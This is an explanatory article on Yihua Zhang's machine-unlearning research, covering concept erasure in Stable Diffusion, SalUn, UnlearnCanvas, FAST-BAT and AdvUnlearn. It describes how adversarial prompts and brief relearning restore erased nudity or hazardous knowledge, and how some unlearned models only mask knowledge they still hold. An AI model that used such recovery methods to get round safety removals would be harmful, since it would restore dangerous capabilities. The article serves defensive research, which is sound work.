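# Yihua Zhang on machine unlearning for diffusion models and its robustness

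## Yihua Zhang, machine unlearning and its use for safety

Yihua Zhang is a machine learning researcher who works on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen data, concepts or abilities no longer affect what it does, without retraining it from scratch. He did his doctoral research at Michigan State University in the Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group, led by Sijia Liu. His unlearning papers, nearly all of them joint work, deal with text-to-image models and large language models. Some propose ways to remove things from these models, and others test whether what was removed can be recovered.

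### Career and public statements

According to his *CV*, Zhang took a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China between 2015 and 2019, interned at JD AI Research for part of 2021, working on the robustness and fairness of systems such as facial recognition, and was a doctoral student at Michigan State from 2022. From November 2023 to August 2024, he worked on unlearning for large general-purpose models as an intern at Cisco Research. IBM then chose him as one of 24 recipients of its 2024 PhD fellowship, a $40,000 award for students within two years of graduating, as Mroczek (2025) reported in *IBM Fellowship to spur MSU research in trustworthy AI*, an article for the university's news site.

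It is unclear whether Zhang has finished his doctorate or where he works now. His CV still lists an internship at Meta AI, which began in September 2024, as current. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists under the name *Yihua Zhang* a 2026 paper on a recommendation system, the subject of that internship. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang co-authored, gives his affiliation as Michigan State in May 2026, but affiliations on papers often lag behind a move.

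Zhang has made few personal statements about AI. In Mroczek's article he said, "We must take transformative AI seriously and plan ahead." Transformative AI commonly means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. He called keeping AI aligned with human values the key challenge, and said his goal was powerful AI that is also trustworthy, rule-following and ethically aligned as it develops. He also welcomed industry's current attention to trustworthy machine learning. In these remarks he gave a motive for his research but no view on regulation, on how soon transformative AI might arrive, or on whether developers should release their models openly. His technical papers, some with ten or more authors, are not evidence of his own opinions on these questions.

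### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning divides the training set into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The original model is trained on both. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Zhang also co-authored, follows the usual practice of treating a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone as the gold standard. This retraining is called exact unlearning, and the forget set cannot have influenced the resulting model because training never used it.

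Approximate unlearning begins with the original model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that training sets, so as to land close to the retrained model at a fraction of the cost. There is a formal way to express "close", which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining yields a spread of possible models, and so does unlearning. An unlearning procedure meets the definition if, for every set R of possible models,

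Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads are identical and no test could tell them apart. Larger values allow a larger gap.

Some methods come with a proof of such a bound, but the proofs rest on assumptions about the data, the model or the algorithm. Researchers therefore check the approximation by experiment for most large networks. In image classification, Fan and colleagues measure accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test data, as well as running time. They also run membership inference attacks, which predict whether a given example was in the training data.

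The usual recipe has two terms. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write it as

minimise over the weights: forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model stops reproducing the forget set, and the retain loss falls as the model performs better on the retain set. The number λ sets how much weight the retain loss gets relative to the forget loss. If λ is too low, the model loses abilities it should keep, and if it is too high, the model can still produce the unwanted material.

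Under the formal definition, unlearning removes only the extra influence of having trained on particular examples, so a properly unlearned model may still get those examples right. If one photograph of a cat is removed from a training set with thousands of them, the retrained model will still recognise the cat in it, and so should the unlearned model. Triantafillou and colleagues contrast this with a cat that someone has mislabelled as a chair. A model trained without that example would have learned nothing that leads it to label the animal a chair, so here unlearning has a visible effect.

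### From personal data to concepts

That is the right result for privacy, because a person who withdraws a photograph wants its influence removed and doesn't care whether the model can recognise cats. Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and most of the early work was a response to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a "right to be forgotten".

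Researchers have since used "unlearning" for the removal of other things too: backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data), social biases, copyrighted books, the styles of particular artists, sexual imagery, and knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. When the target is a dangerous ability, unlearning can satisfy the privacy definition and still fail. If a developer removes the influence of fifty documents about a pathogen, the model may still be able to give the same instructions from what it learned elsewhere.

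Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose calling the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of everything those examples represent. In their preliminary definition of unlearning, the target is a model trained without any example of the behaviour, but the algorithm receives only some representative examples of it. The two problems coincide if the forget set includes every instance. Otherwise, the examples do not determine the limits of the concept. Ten pictures in the manner of Van Gogh, for instance, could represent Van Gogh's style, Post-Impressionism, or thickly painted landscapes.

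The difficulty is practical as well as logical. As Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnlearnCanvas*, the benchmark for image generators that Yihua Zhang led, people usually want to remove abstract concepts from these models, and the training images behind a concept can be hard to locate. Retraining without those images is the gold standard, but it requires a list of them. This is possible in small experiments where the images are already sorted by class, unlike pictures collected from the internet. In the SalUn paper, Fan and colleagues removed the airplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained a generator on the rest. When they asked the retrained model for an airplane, it produced unrelated images, and the other classes kept their quality.

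For image generators, Fan and colleagues aim for a model that stops producing the undesired content but still produces normal images well. This behaviour is easier to measure than closeness to a retrained model, but it is a weaker standard, since a model can pass every test of its outputs while the ability to produce the content remains in its weights. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that Liu led and Zhang did not co-author, lists the precise scope of a removal and adversarial testing among the points the field had overlooked.

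### Filters and refusals

An output filter is a separate program that inspects a finished image or answer and blocks it if it looks harmful, without changing the model. Refusal training does change the model's weights, but it targets the model's replies. Developers train the model on examples in which a dangerous request is politely refused. In *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a set of slides for a talk, Liu distinguishes alignment training, which shapes a model's responses, from unlearning, which should erase the influence of the targeted knowledge so deeply that nobody can easily recover it.

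In practice the distinction is not always clear, because some methods called unlearning train a language model to answer "I don't know". Gu and colleagues tested one of them, IDK+AP, on hazardous biology. The trained model refused a large share of open-ended questions, but its accuracy stayed high on multiple-choice questions about the same material, where a model without the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. They call this masked knowledge. In their preliminary experiments, this type of training tended to tie "I don't know" to particular phrasings, so the model often did not refuse a reworded question.

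Whether a model refuses to answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the knowledge has been removed. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the material to be forgotten. Gu and colleagues found that RMU was effective at removing the target knowledge, but when they asked the model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over its cardiovascular risks, it made up a description of the drug.

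### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Image generators need a different treatment because they produce each image in many small steps. During training, the developer adds random noise to a captioned image and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean image is left. The model's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which its UNet uses to predict the noise. At every step, the program combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made with an empty prompt to control how strongly the prompt affects the picture. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model in most of the experiments by Zhang and his co-authors, does all this on a compressed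 version of the image to save computation. To remove a concept, a researcher can retrain the UNet, so that the same prompt leads to different noise predictions, or the text encoder, so that the prompt no longer produces the same numbers.

### Bi-level optimisation

Zhang's other main subject supplies much of the mathematics for making such removals hold. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, describe a class of problems in which one optimisation sits inside another:

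minimise f(θ, φ*) over θ, where φ* is the φ that minimises g(θ, φ).

One can read this as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader picks θ, knowing that the follower will then pick whatever φ is best for its own objective g.

Their opening example is the choice of training data. Suppose a team has 50,000 images but can train on only 1,000. The upper problem is to pick the 1,000 that give the best model, judged on separate validation data. The lower problem is to train a model on the images picked. Neither can be solved alone, because training requires a selection, and the team can't judge that selection until the model is trained. This dependence also makes the mathematics harder. When θ changes, the best solution to the lower problem changes too, so the slope of the upper objective includes an extra term for that shift, which often takes a lot of computation.

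The extra term drops out when the follower's objective is the exact opposite of the leader's (g = −f) and the follower can choose any φ. At the follower's best answer, f is then flat in φ, so a small shift in φ has no first-order effect on f. This special case, min-max optimisation, is much easier to handle. Robust unlearning uses both the general and min-max forms, with the developer as leader and an attacker as follower. The attacker may alter the prompt, as in AdvUnlearn, or the weights, as in sharpness-aware unlearning.

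### The case for unlearning as a safety tool

The joint papers argue for this work in their introductions, and the argument belongs to all their co-authors. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), led by Yimeng Zhang with Yihua Zhang as a co-author, traces unsafe images to the internet material on which generators train. This premise is hard to dispute, since a public collection of prompts, I2P, leads ordinary versions of these models to produce nudity, violence and similar content.

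The next premise is that retraining costs too much. Fan, Jia and colleagues say it is often infeasible for language models. Unlearning certainly saves a lot of time. In the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, seven of the nine methods took less than half an hour to change Stable Diffusion. But the premise applies only to models that already exist. A developer starting a new training run can clean the data first, and the AdvUnlearn paper lists retraining on curated data among the known remedies. Unlearning is most useful when a problem comes to light after training or when cleaning has missed something.

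Developers of image generators first relied on safety checkers, which are filters that inspect the output, but the AdvUnlearn paper reports that these proved inadequate. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the checker out. This is a good reason not to depend on filters alone, but a company that serves a model from its own machines can still combine a filter with unlearning.

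From these premises the papers conclude that developers should change the model itself. This conclusion also assumes that the change removes the ability rather than hiding it, and later evidence tests that assumption. Liu's slides illustrate the worry with a story in which a mother asks her son to take out the trash, he hides it in his room, and the dog finds it after sniffing a small sample. The dog represents a relearning attack, in which someone briefly trains the unlearned model on a few of the forgotten examples. When Fan, Jia and colleagues did this to a language model with as few as 20 examples, its harmful answers returned. UnlearnCanvas reported a similar sign in image generators, where removing more styles partly brought back styles removed earlier.

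Twenty examples could hardly teach a model a field of hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The cleanest check would be to give the same twenty examples to a model that had never trained on the material, but such a model seldom exists at this scale. How much it matters that the knowledge is hidden rather than removed depends on who holds the weights. If outsiders can only send prompts to a company's server, they can do little with an ability that no prompt can bring out. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, so the removal has to survive that training.

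## Erasing a concept from an image generator and measuring the result

Chongyu Fan and Jiancheng Liu led the work on SalUn (short for "saliency unlearning"), which appeared in 2023. Fan and colleagues developed it because unlearning methods that worked on image classifiers failed on image generators. When they tried to make a small generator forget airplanes, two methods ruined its pictures of other things: gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set, and random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images. Further training on only the retain set left the airplanes in place. SalUn tries to avoid both problems by changing only some of the weights.

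### How SalUn works

The first step is to find the weights that matter most for the forget set. The program computes a forgetting loss at the original weights, which for a generator is the ordinary noise-prediction error on the forget set. It then takes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast this loss changes when the weight changes slightly. A threshold γ turns the gradient into a mask with one entry per weight:

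m = 1 if |gradient of the forgetting loss at the original weights| ≥ γ, and m = 0 otherwise.

By default γ is the median magnitude, so about half the weights get a 1. Training may change these and must leave the rest alone:

unlearned weights = original weights + m × change.

For example, a network with only four weights might have gradients of 0.9, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.2. The median of their absolute values is 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6. The first and third gradients are at least that large in absolute value, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). If a later training step would change the weights by −0.05, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, SalUn changes them by −0.05, 0, 0.03 and 0.

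The second step trains the selected weights to link the forgotten material to something else. For a classifier, SalUn minimises

average of CE(x, y′) over the forget set + α × average of CE(x, y) over the retain set,

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, x is an image, y is its true label and y′ is a random wrong one. The number α sets the weight of the retain term. For a generator, the objective is

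average of ‖ε(x_t | c′) − ε(x_t | c)‖² over the forget set + β × noise-prediction loss on the retain set.

Here x_t is a noisy image of the forgotten concept c, c′ is some other concept, and ε is the noise that the model predicts when given one or the other as its prompt. Reducing the first term brings the predictions for the two prompts closer together, so the model generates similar kinds of pictures from both. To remove nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images from "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes", and used the second prompt as c′. The first term would also be small if the clothed prompt began to produce nude people, so the retain term, computed on the clothed images, steers the model toward producing clothed people from both prompts.

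### SalUn's own results

Fan and colleagues first compared SalUn with exact unlearning on CIFAR-10. They had a classifier unlearn a random 10% or 50% of its training images, compared it with a retrained model on the three accuracies (forget, retain and test) and the membership inference attack, and averaged the four differences. SalUn's average gap was 1.15 percentage points at 10% and 2.65 at 50%. The best competing method at 10% was ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which pushes many weights to zero and had a gap of 2.26. At 50% it was boundary expanding, which moves the classifier's decision boundaries and had a gap of 3.72. At 10%, SalUn took under three minutes and retraining took 43.

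The 0.2% gap reported in the paper's abstract is the most flattering number from the 50% experiment. It covers one of the four measures, unlearning accuracy (UA), which for a classifier is the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong. UA was 7.75% for SalUn and 7.91% for the retrained model. In the same experiment, SalUn classified 94.28% of the retained images correctly, against 100% for the retrained model.

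The mask seems to matter, though how much depends on the method it is added to. When 10% of the training data was to be forgotten, adding the mask to random labelling cut the average gap from 7.15 to 1.15 points, but adding it to gradient ascent only cut the gap from 4.12 to 4.06. The median is also not always the right threshold. A generator with only 10% of its weights frozen forgot airplanes but produced worse images, while one with 90% frozen still drew airplanes. In the classification tests, larger forget sets called for freezing more of the network.

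For generators, UA is instead the share of images, made from prompts that name the forgotten target, in which a separate classifier does not recognise that target, so higher is better. Fan and colleagues removed each of the ten classes of Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet categories such as churches and golf balls, from Stable Diffusion. SalUn's UA averaged 99.82%, compared with 99.40% for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model to steer away from a named concept, and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. They had no retrained Stable Diffusion to compare with.

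UA also gives the same score to a good replacement and an image of pure noise, because neither contains a church. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, a program passes two sets of images through a recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean and spread, and calculates the distance between the summaries. Lower is better, and on Imagenette SalUn scored 1.22, against 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. FID values are comparable only within one set-up, because they depend on the reference images. Because FID also describes whole sets, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, computed it on prompts unrelated to the target and used a separate aesthetic score for single images made from prompts that name the target.

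### UnlearnCanvas

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested their methods on a few targets they chose themselves. The SalUn paper covered eleven objects and no artistic styles. UnlearnCanvas offers a common set of 60 styles and 20 objects. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 photographs of each object and used the photo-editing service Fotor to render every photograph in every style. This produced 24,000 stylised images, each labelled with its object and style, such as "dog" and "Van Gogh".

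Suppose an artist's estate wants a model to forget Van Gogh's style, but users still want pictures of dogs. WikiArt, an older collection of paintings, has style labels but no object labels, so researchers can't use it to check whether the model can still draw dogs. Styles in WikiArt are also hard to recognise. A classifier trained on the collection correctly identified the style of 85.4% of its test paintings, but only 56.7% of images generated by a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the same paintings. On UnlearnCanvas, the figure for generated images was 98.8%, so if a model produces the wrong style after unlearning, the unlearning is very probably the cause. However, "Van Gogh" in UnlearnCanvas means one consistent photo effect, which may be easier to isolate than a real painter's varied work.

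The test has four phases. In the first, the team fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection until it can draw every style and object, and trains classifiers to recognise them. In the second, they apply an unlearning method to remove one target, here the Van Gogh style. In the third, the altered model generates images from prompts about the target, about other styles and about objects. In the fourth, the classifiers label these images, which gives three scores:

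- UA is the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images in other styles, such as Picasso's, that still have the right style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of images that still show the right object, for example a dog when the prompt asks for a dog.

When the target is an object, the other objects count as in-domain and the styles as cross-domain. Zhang and colleagues also recorded FID, running time, memory and storage. They tested nine methods on 50 of the styles and all the objects, and reserved ten styles for later work. The table shows three of the methods. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) uses a single calculation, rather than gradual training, to set new values for the layers that connect the prompt to the image.

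| Measure | ESD | UCE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style UA | 98.58% | 98.40% | 86.26% |
| Style IRA | 80.97% | 60.22% | 90.39% |
| Style CRA | 93.96% | 47.71% | 95.08% |
| Object UA | 92.15% | 94.31% | 86.91% |
| Object IRA | 55.78% | 39.35% | 96.35% |
| Object CRA | 44.23% | 34.67% | 99.59% |
| FID | 65.55 | 182.01 | 61.05 |

ESD and UCE look equally good at removing styles when judged on UA alone, and both beat SalUn, which had narrowly beaten ESD in UA on Imagenette. But after UCE removed a style, fewer than half the images showed the right object. SalUn failed to remove the target in about one image in seven but left almost everything else intact. Which method is better depends on the purpose. SalUn's failures could be more acceptable in an art tool that must drop one style than in a service that must never show nudity.

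The images generated in place of a removed object help explain the difference. ESD pushes the model away from the target without specifying a substitute. Its images often had no clear object, so the classifier mostly labelled them as sea or trees. SalUn trains the model towards a substitute, and its images shifted to eleven different objects with recognisable outlines.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that cross-domain ability is harder to keep than in-domain ability. Their results support this for eight of the nine methods when the target is an object, but only for six when it is a style. SalUn is an exception in both cases.

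### Harder requests

Sometimes the request is narrower, such as forgetting dogs in Van Gogh's style while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. On 50 such pairs, ESD had a UA of 91.42%, but its style consistency, the accuracy on other objects in the same style, fell to 4.88%, so it had in effect erased the whole style. SalUn kept 62.45% style consistency, but its UA was only 42.21%. The scoring partly explains this contrast, because it rewards methods that erase both the object and the style. An image counts as a success only if the classifier finds neither, so a dog in Picasso's style counts as a failure even though the model has avoided the forbidden pair.

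Requests may also come one after another. Zhang and colleagues removed six styles in turn and, after each removal, tested all the styles removed so far. By the end, UA for the first style had fallen from 100% to 75% with ESD and from 84% to 64% with SalUn. They call this the rebound effect. Retention, measured as the average of IRA and CRA, also fell, from 77.46% to 12.95% for ESD and from 85.43% to 60.19% for SalUn. UCE showed no rebound on the first style, but its retention had fallen to 11.31%. The lack of rebound is therefore not evidence of a cleaner removal, because a model that can barely draw anything will seldom draw the forgotten style.

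All these tests use straightforward prompts. When the team used adversarial prompts, which an attacker alters to bring the erased content back, UA fell below 60% for all nine methods.

Zhang and colleagues name two limits of their benchmark: it covers only particular versions of Stable Diffusion, and only text-to-image generation. Another limit is that the first phase gives the model extra training on the same styles it has to unlearn shortly afterward. A concept it learned from millions of scattered internet images may be harder to remove.

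### Later tests of the same methods

The results above date from 2023 and 2024. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested SalUn and 12 other methods on nudity, violence and horror. Stronger erasure often lowered overall image quality. Most methods gained little from more training data, but unlearning techniques were very sensitive to the amount, so the team advises against them when data is scarce. They class SalUn as needing both images and text, and ESD and UCE as needing only text.

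Several other benchmarks leave out SalUn but test things that UnlearnCanvas did not, such as whether a concept stays erased when the prompt doesn't name it. UnlearnCanvas prompts name the target. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) also uses descriptions, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. It covers 206 concepts, from everyday objects to celebrities and company logos. After ESD had removed an object, 89.7% of images were free of it when the prompt named it, but only 61.7% when the prompt described it at length. For UCE, the figures were 82.6% and 73.8%.

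An ordinary user could type these descriptions by chance, with no intent to attack the model. With long descriptions, ESD did cut the share of images showing the object, from about 77% in the original model to 38%. A high UA may therefore largely reflect a broken link between a word and a picture.

IRA can also hide serious damage to two or three concepts close to the target, because it averages over all the remaining styles or objects. Wei and colleagues measured these neighbours separately. After ESD removed an object, the model drew randomly chosen other objects correctly 87.8% of the time, but similar ones only 74.6%. The original model scored about 94% on both. With several methods, removing bicycles also made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) is another benchmark of this kind of damage.

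Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, call the damage "interference" and argue that earlier researchers tested too few concepts because they assumed only similar ones would be affected. They propose removing each concept in a set separately, then testing every altered model on the whole set. In one of their examples, removing George W. Bush from a model also damaged its images of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

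### Longer sequences

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Lee, Mai and colleagues, including SalUn co-lead Fan, extended UnlearnCanvas from six consecutive requests to twelve. They tested two methods, one of them Concept Ablation, which teaches the model to treat the target as a harmless substitute. UA stayed high throughout, but after a few requests the models could no longer draw unrelated things. In the UnlearnCanvas experiment, by contrast, Concept Ablation's UA for the first style had fallen to 40% after six requests. Zhang and colleagues' version averaged only about 61% UA on single styles, so the rebound may depend on how strongly a method first removes the target.

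Lee and colleagues traced the collapse to drift, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Drift grew with every request when they removed concepts one at a time, but stayed nearly constant when they went back to the original model and removed all the concepts together. Going back each time works better but takes more computation as the list of concepts grows.

They therefore tried cheaper ways to limit drift. One is close to SalUn's mask: for each request, the program multiplies every weight by its gradient and updates only the weights with the largest products. This improved retention, which is indirect support for the idea behind SalUn, although they did not test SalUn itself. Another protects neighbours of the target. The program collects the text representations of similar concepts, finds the directions they span, and removes from each update the part that lies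 along those directions:

g′ = (I − P)g,

where g is the original update and P projects onto the directions to protect. To a first approximation, the update then leaves the similar concepts unchanged. This gave the best in-domain retention of the remedies they tried.

In these experiments, in-domain ability was harder to keep than cross-domain ability. Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite from single removals, but the result fits SalUn's scores and Wei and colleagues' finding that erasure most degrades similar concepts.

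Rebound may also be avoidable. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that styles erased with its method never reappeared during later requests, and illustrates this with sample images from its own test.

### Newer generators

*EraseAnything++* (2026) describes how image generators newer than those in these benchmarks, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, replace the UNet with a transformer that handles text and image together as sequences, and learn a straight path from noise to image. The paper tests erasure on Flux and on the video generator Open-Sora. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) reports removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of Flux, where shorter training did less harm to other concepts.

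The UnlearnCanvas measures are easy to apply to newer models because they need only images and a classifier. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports UA and in-domain retain accuracy on Flux, including for versions of ESD and UCE adapted to that model, but its main comparison does not include SalUn. SalUn's mask formula does not require a UNet, so a researcher could compute the mask for Flux too. The SalUn scores reported here come from older models, so how well the method would work on Flux is an open question.

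Standard benchmarks have been slow to follow. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues released *eval-unlearn*, a shared toolkit, in September 2026 because researchers were still testing their methods under different conditions. It compares twelve techniques, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and SalUn is not among them. It leaves even the later Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work.

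## Erasure that withstands adversarial prompts

Unlearning accuracy measures how often a model avoids generating the forgotten target with ordinary prompts. Robustness to inputs is a stricter requirement because the model must avoid the target even when someone has deliberately altered the prompt to bring it back. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which such an attack succeeds, so lower is better. The same model can perform very differently on the two measures. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), the erased concept appeared in 26.5% of an ESD model's images with ordinary prompts and in 66.7% with adversarial ones. For UCE, the figures were 18.5% and 36.9%.

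Yimeng Zhang led and Yihua Zhang co-authored the OPTML group's 2023 paper on an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk. The paper found that altered prompts can bring back concepts that unlearning had supposedly erased. The group responded with AdvUnlearn, which adapts a defence developed for image classifiers. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still describes many erasure methods as leaving traces of the concept behind.

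### Adversarial training and FAST-BAT

An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image's pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. Adversarial training treats this as a contest. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that does the most damage, and then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly:

minimise over θ: average over training images of [maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

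Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the attacker's change. A limit on δ keeps the change small. For example, 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The search for δ normally takes several steps for every training step, which requires a lot of computation. Fast-AT, a faster version from 2020, takes only one. It starts from a random change and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk of using only one step. At some point in training, the model may learn to withstand only the one-step attacks it trains with, so its accuracy against them rises sharply while its accuracy against stronger, multi-step attacks drops to zero.

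Yihua Zhang worked on this problem before he worked on image generators. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, a paper that he co-led and that first appeared in 2021, rewrote the contest as a bi-level problem:

minimise over θ: average of loss(θ, x + δ*, y), where δ* minimises attack loss(θ, δ) over the allowed δ.

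If the attack loss is the training loss with a minus sign, this is the same contest as before. But the attack loss can also be something else, and that freedom let the team work out which problem Fast-AT solves. Its single step turns out to be the exact solution of a simplified inner problem, in which a straight line replaces the attack loss near the starting point z:

minimise over the allowed δ: s · (δ − z) + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖².

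The vector s contains the sign, +1 or −1, of the attack loss's gradient at each pixel, and the squared term keeps δ close to z. The solution is δ* = z − s/λ, clipped to the allowed range. This is the Fast-AT step with step size 1/λ.

Fast-AT uses only the sign of the gradient, which almost never flips when the weights change a little, so δ* stays where it is. Fast-AT therefore trains the model as though the attacker would not react to the change. The team's own method, FAST-BAT, uses the gradient itself, so δ* shifts with the weights and the training step includes an extra term for that shift. This term would vanish in an exact min-max problem, but it remains here because a single step only approximates the worst case. To reduce computation, the team assumed that the attack loss has no curvature in the pixels, which is roughly true of the common networks built from piecewise linear functions.

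The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of untouched test images the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a 50-step attack.

| Data and attack limit | Standard, Fast-AT | Standard, FAST-BAT | Robust, Fast-AT | Robust, FAST-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.39% | 79.97% | 45.49% | 48.83% |
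| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 44.15% | 68.16% | 21.83% | 27.69% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 52.62% | 50.19% | 24.66% | 26.49% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 21.32% | 39.29% | 8.62% | 13.97% |

At the smaller limit, FAST-BAT has two or three points more robust accuracy than Fast-AT and about as much less standard accuracy. At the larger limit, it is better on both, with a 24-point lead in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of that lead is due to Fast-AT's poor performance there. In the same setting, ordinary adversarial training with just two attack steps matched FAST-BAT's standard accuracy at 68.04%, but its robust accuracy was lower at 24.30%. FAST-BAT's gain of about three points in robust accuracy over the two-step method is probably the fairer measure of what it adds. FAST-BAT also took 61.4 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data, against 23.1 for Fast-AT.

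Wang and colleagues later found that several fast methods only delay the collapse on harder tasks. They did not include FAST-BAT in that comparison, so their result doesn't show whether it has the same weakness.

### From classifiers to erasure

AdvUnlearn applies the contest to prompts. The inner problem finds the worst prompt, and the outer problem erases the concept under that prompt:

minimise over θ: erasure loss(θ, c*), where c* minimises attack loss(θ, c′) over prompts c′ close to c.

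The prompt c names the concept, and the attack loss is low when c′ makes the model produce that concept again. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues chose the bi-level form because the attacker's objective here is not the exact opposite of the defender's. Training alternates between the two problems for 1,000 rounds, so it always uses prompts that work against the model's current weights.

For the erasure loss they used the objective of ESD:

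average of ‖ε(x_t | c) − [ε₀(x_t | ∅) − η(ε₀(x_t | c) − ε₀(x_t | ∅))]‖².

Here ε is again the noise prediction of the model being trained, ε₀ is the original model's prediction, and ∅ is an empty prompt. Suppose that at one point of the image the original model predicts 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.8 with the word "nudity", so the word raises the prediction by 0.3. With η = 1, ESD trains the new model to predict 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for that word, which moves generation away from nudity. AdvUnlearn replaces c with the worst-case prompt c*.

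This loss contains nothing to protect other images, so the team added a retain term:

γ × average over retain prompts r of ‖ε(x_t | r) − ε₀(x_t | r)‖².

It penalises the new model for departing from the original on 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. A language model first removed any prompts related to the target. Without this filter, the final ASR for nudity was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, presumably because some of the prompts taught the model to keep the concept it was supposed to erase.

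### The nudity experiment

The main experiment removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team took test prompts from I2P, attacked each version of the model with UnlearnDiffAtk, and used an automatic detector to look for nudity in the resulting images. They computed FID on images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions.

| Version | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
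| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with the retain term | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| The same on the text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| One-step AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |
| ESD alone | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| SalUn | UNet | 11.27% | 33.62 |

Adversarial training of the UNet cut ESD's attack success rate (ASR) by 30 points but visibly damaged ordinary pictures. Adding the retain term repaired most of that damage but lost most of the robustness gain. Applying the same training to the text encoder instead gave the lowest ASR so far and slightly better images than the UNet version. The text encoder is also smaller, so it trains faster.

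ESD alone, applied to the text encoder, has a far lower ASR, but its FID of 59.10 means that the quality of ordinary images is much worse, so the low ASR partly reflects a damaged model. EraseDiff, another erasure method, is a more extreme case. Its ASR is 2.11%, but its FID is 233.31 and it produces similar images whatever the prompt.

SalUn is clearly more robust than AdvUnlearn, and its images are not ruined. Its FID is much worse, but its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, is almost the same (0.287 against 0.290, where the original model has 0.311). AdvUnlearn's advantage is therefore that its images look more realistic, and someone who cares mostly about blocking nudity could reasonably prefer SalUn. AdvUnlearn can also be adjusted to trade robustness for a better CLIP score. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but raised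 the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%.

The one-step variant uses Fast-AT's shortcut, including its use of the gradient's sign, without FAST-BAT's extra term. Each round takes 12.13 seconds instead of 78.57, so 1,000 rounds on one graphics card take about three and a half hours instead of nearly 22. However, the attack success rate (ASR) is almost eight points higher.

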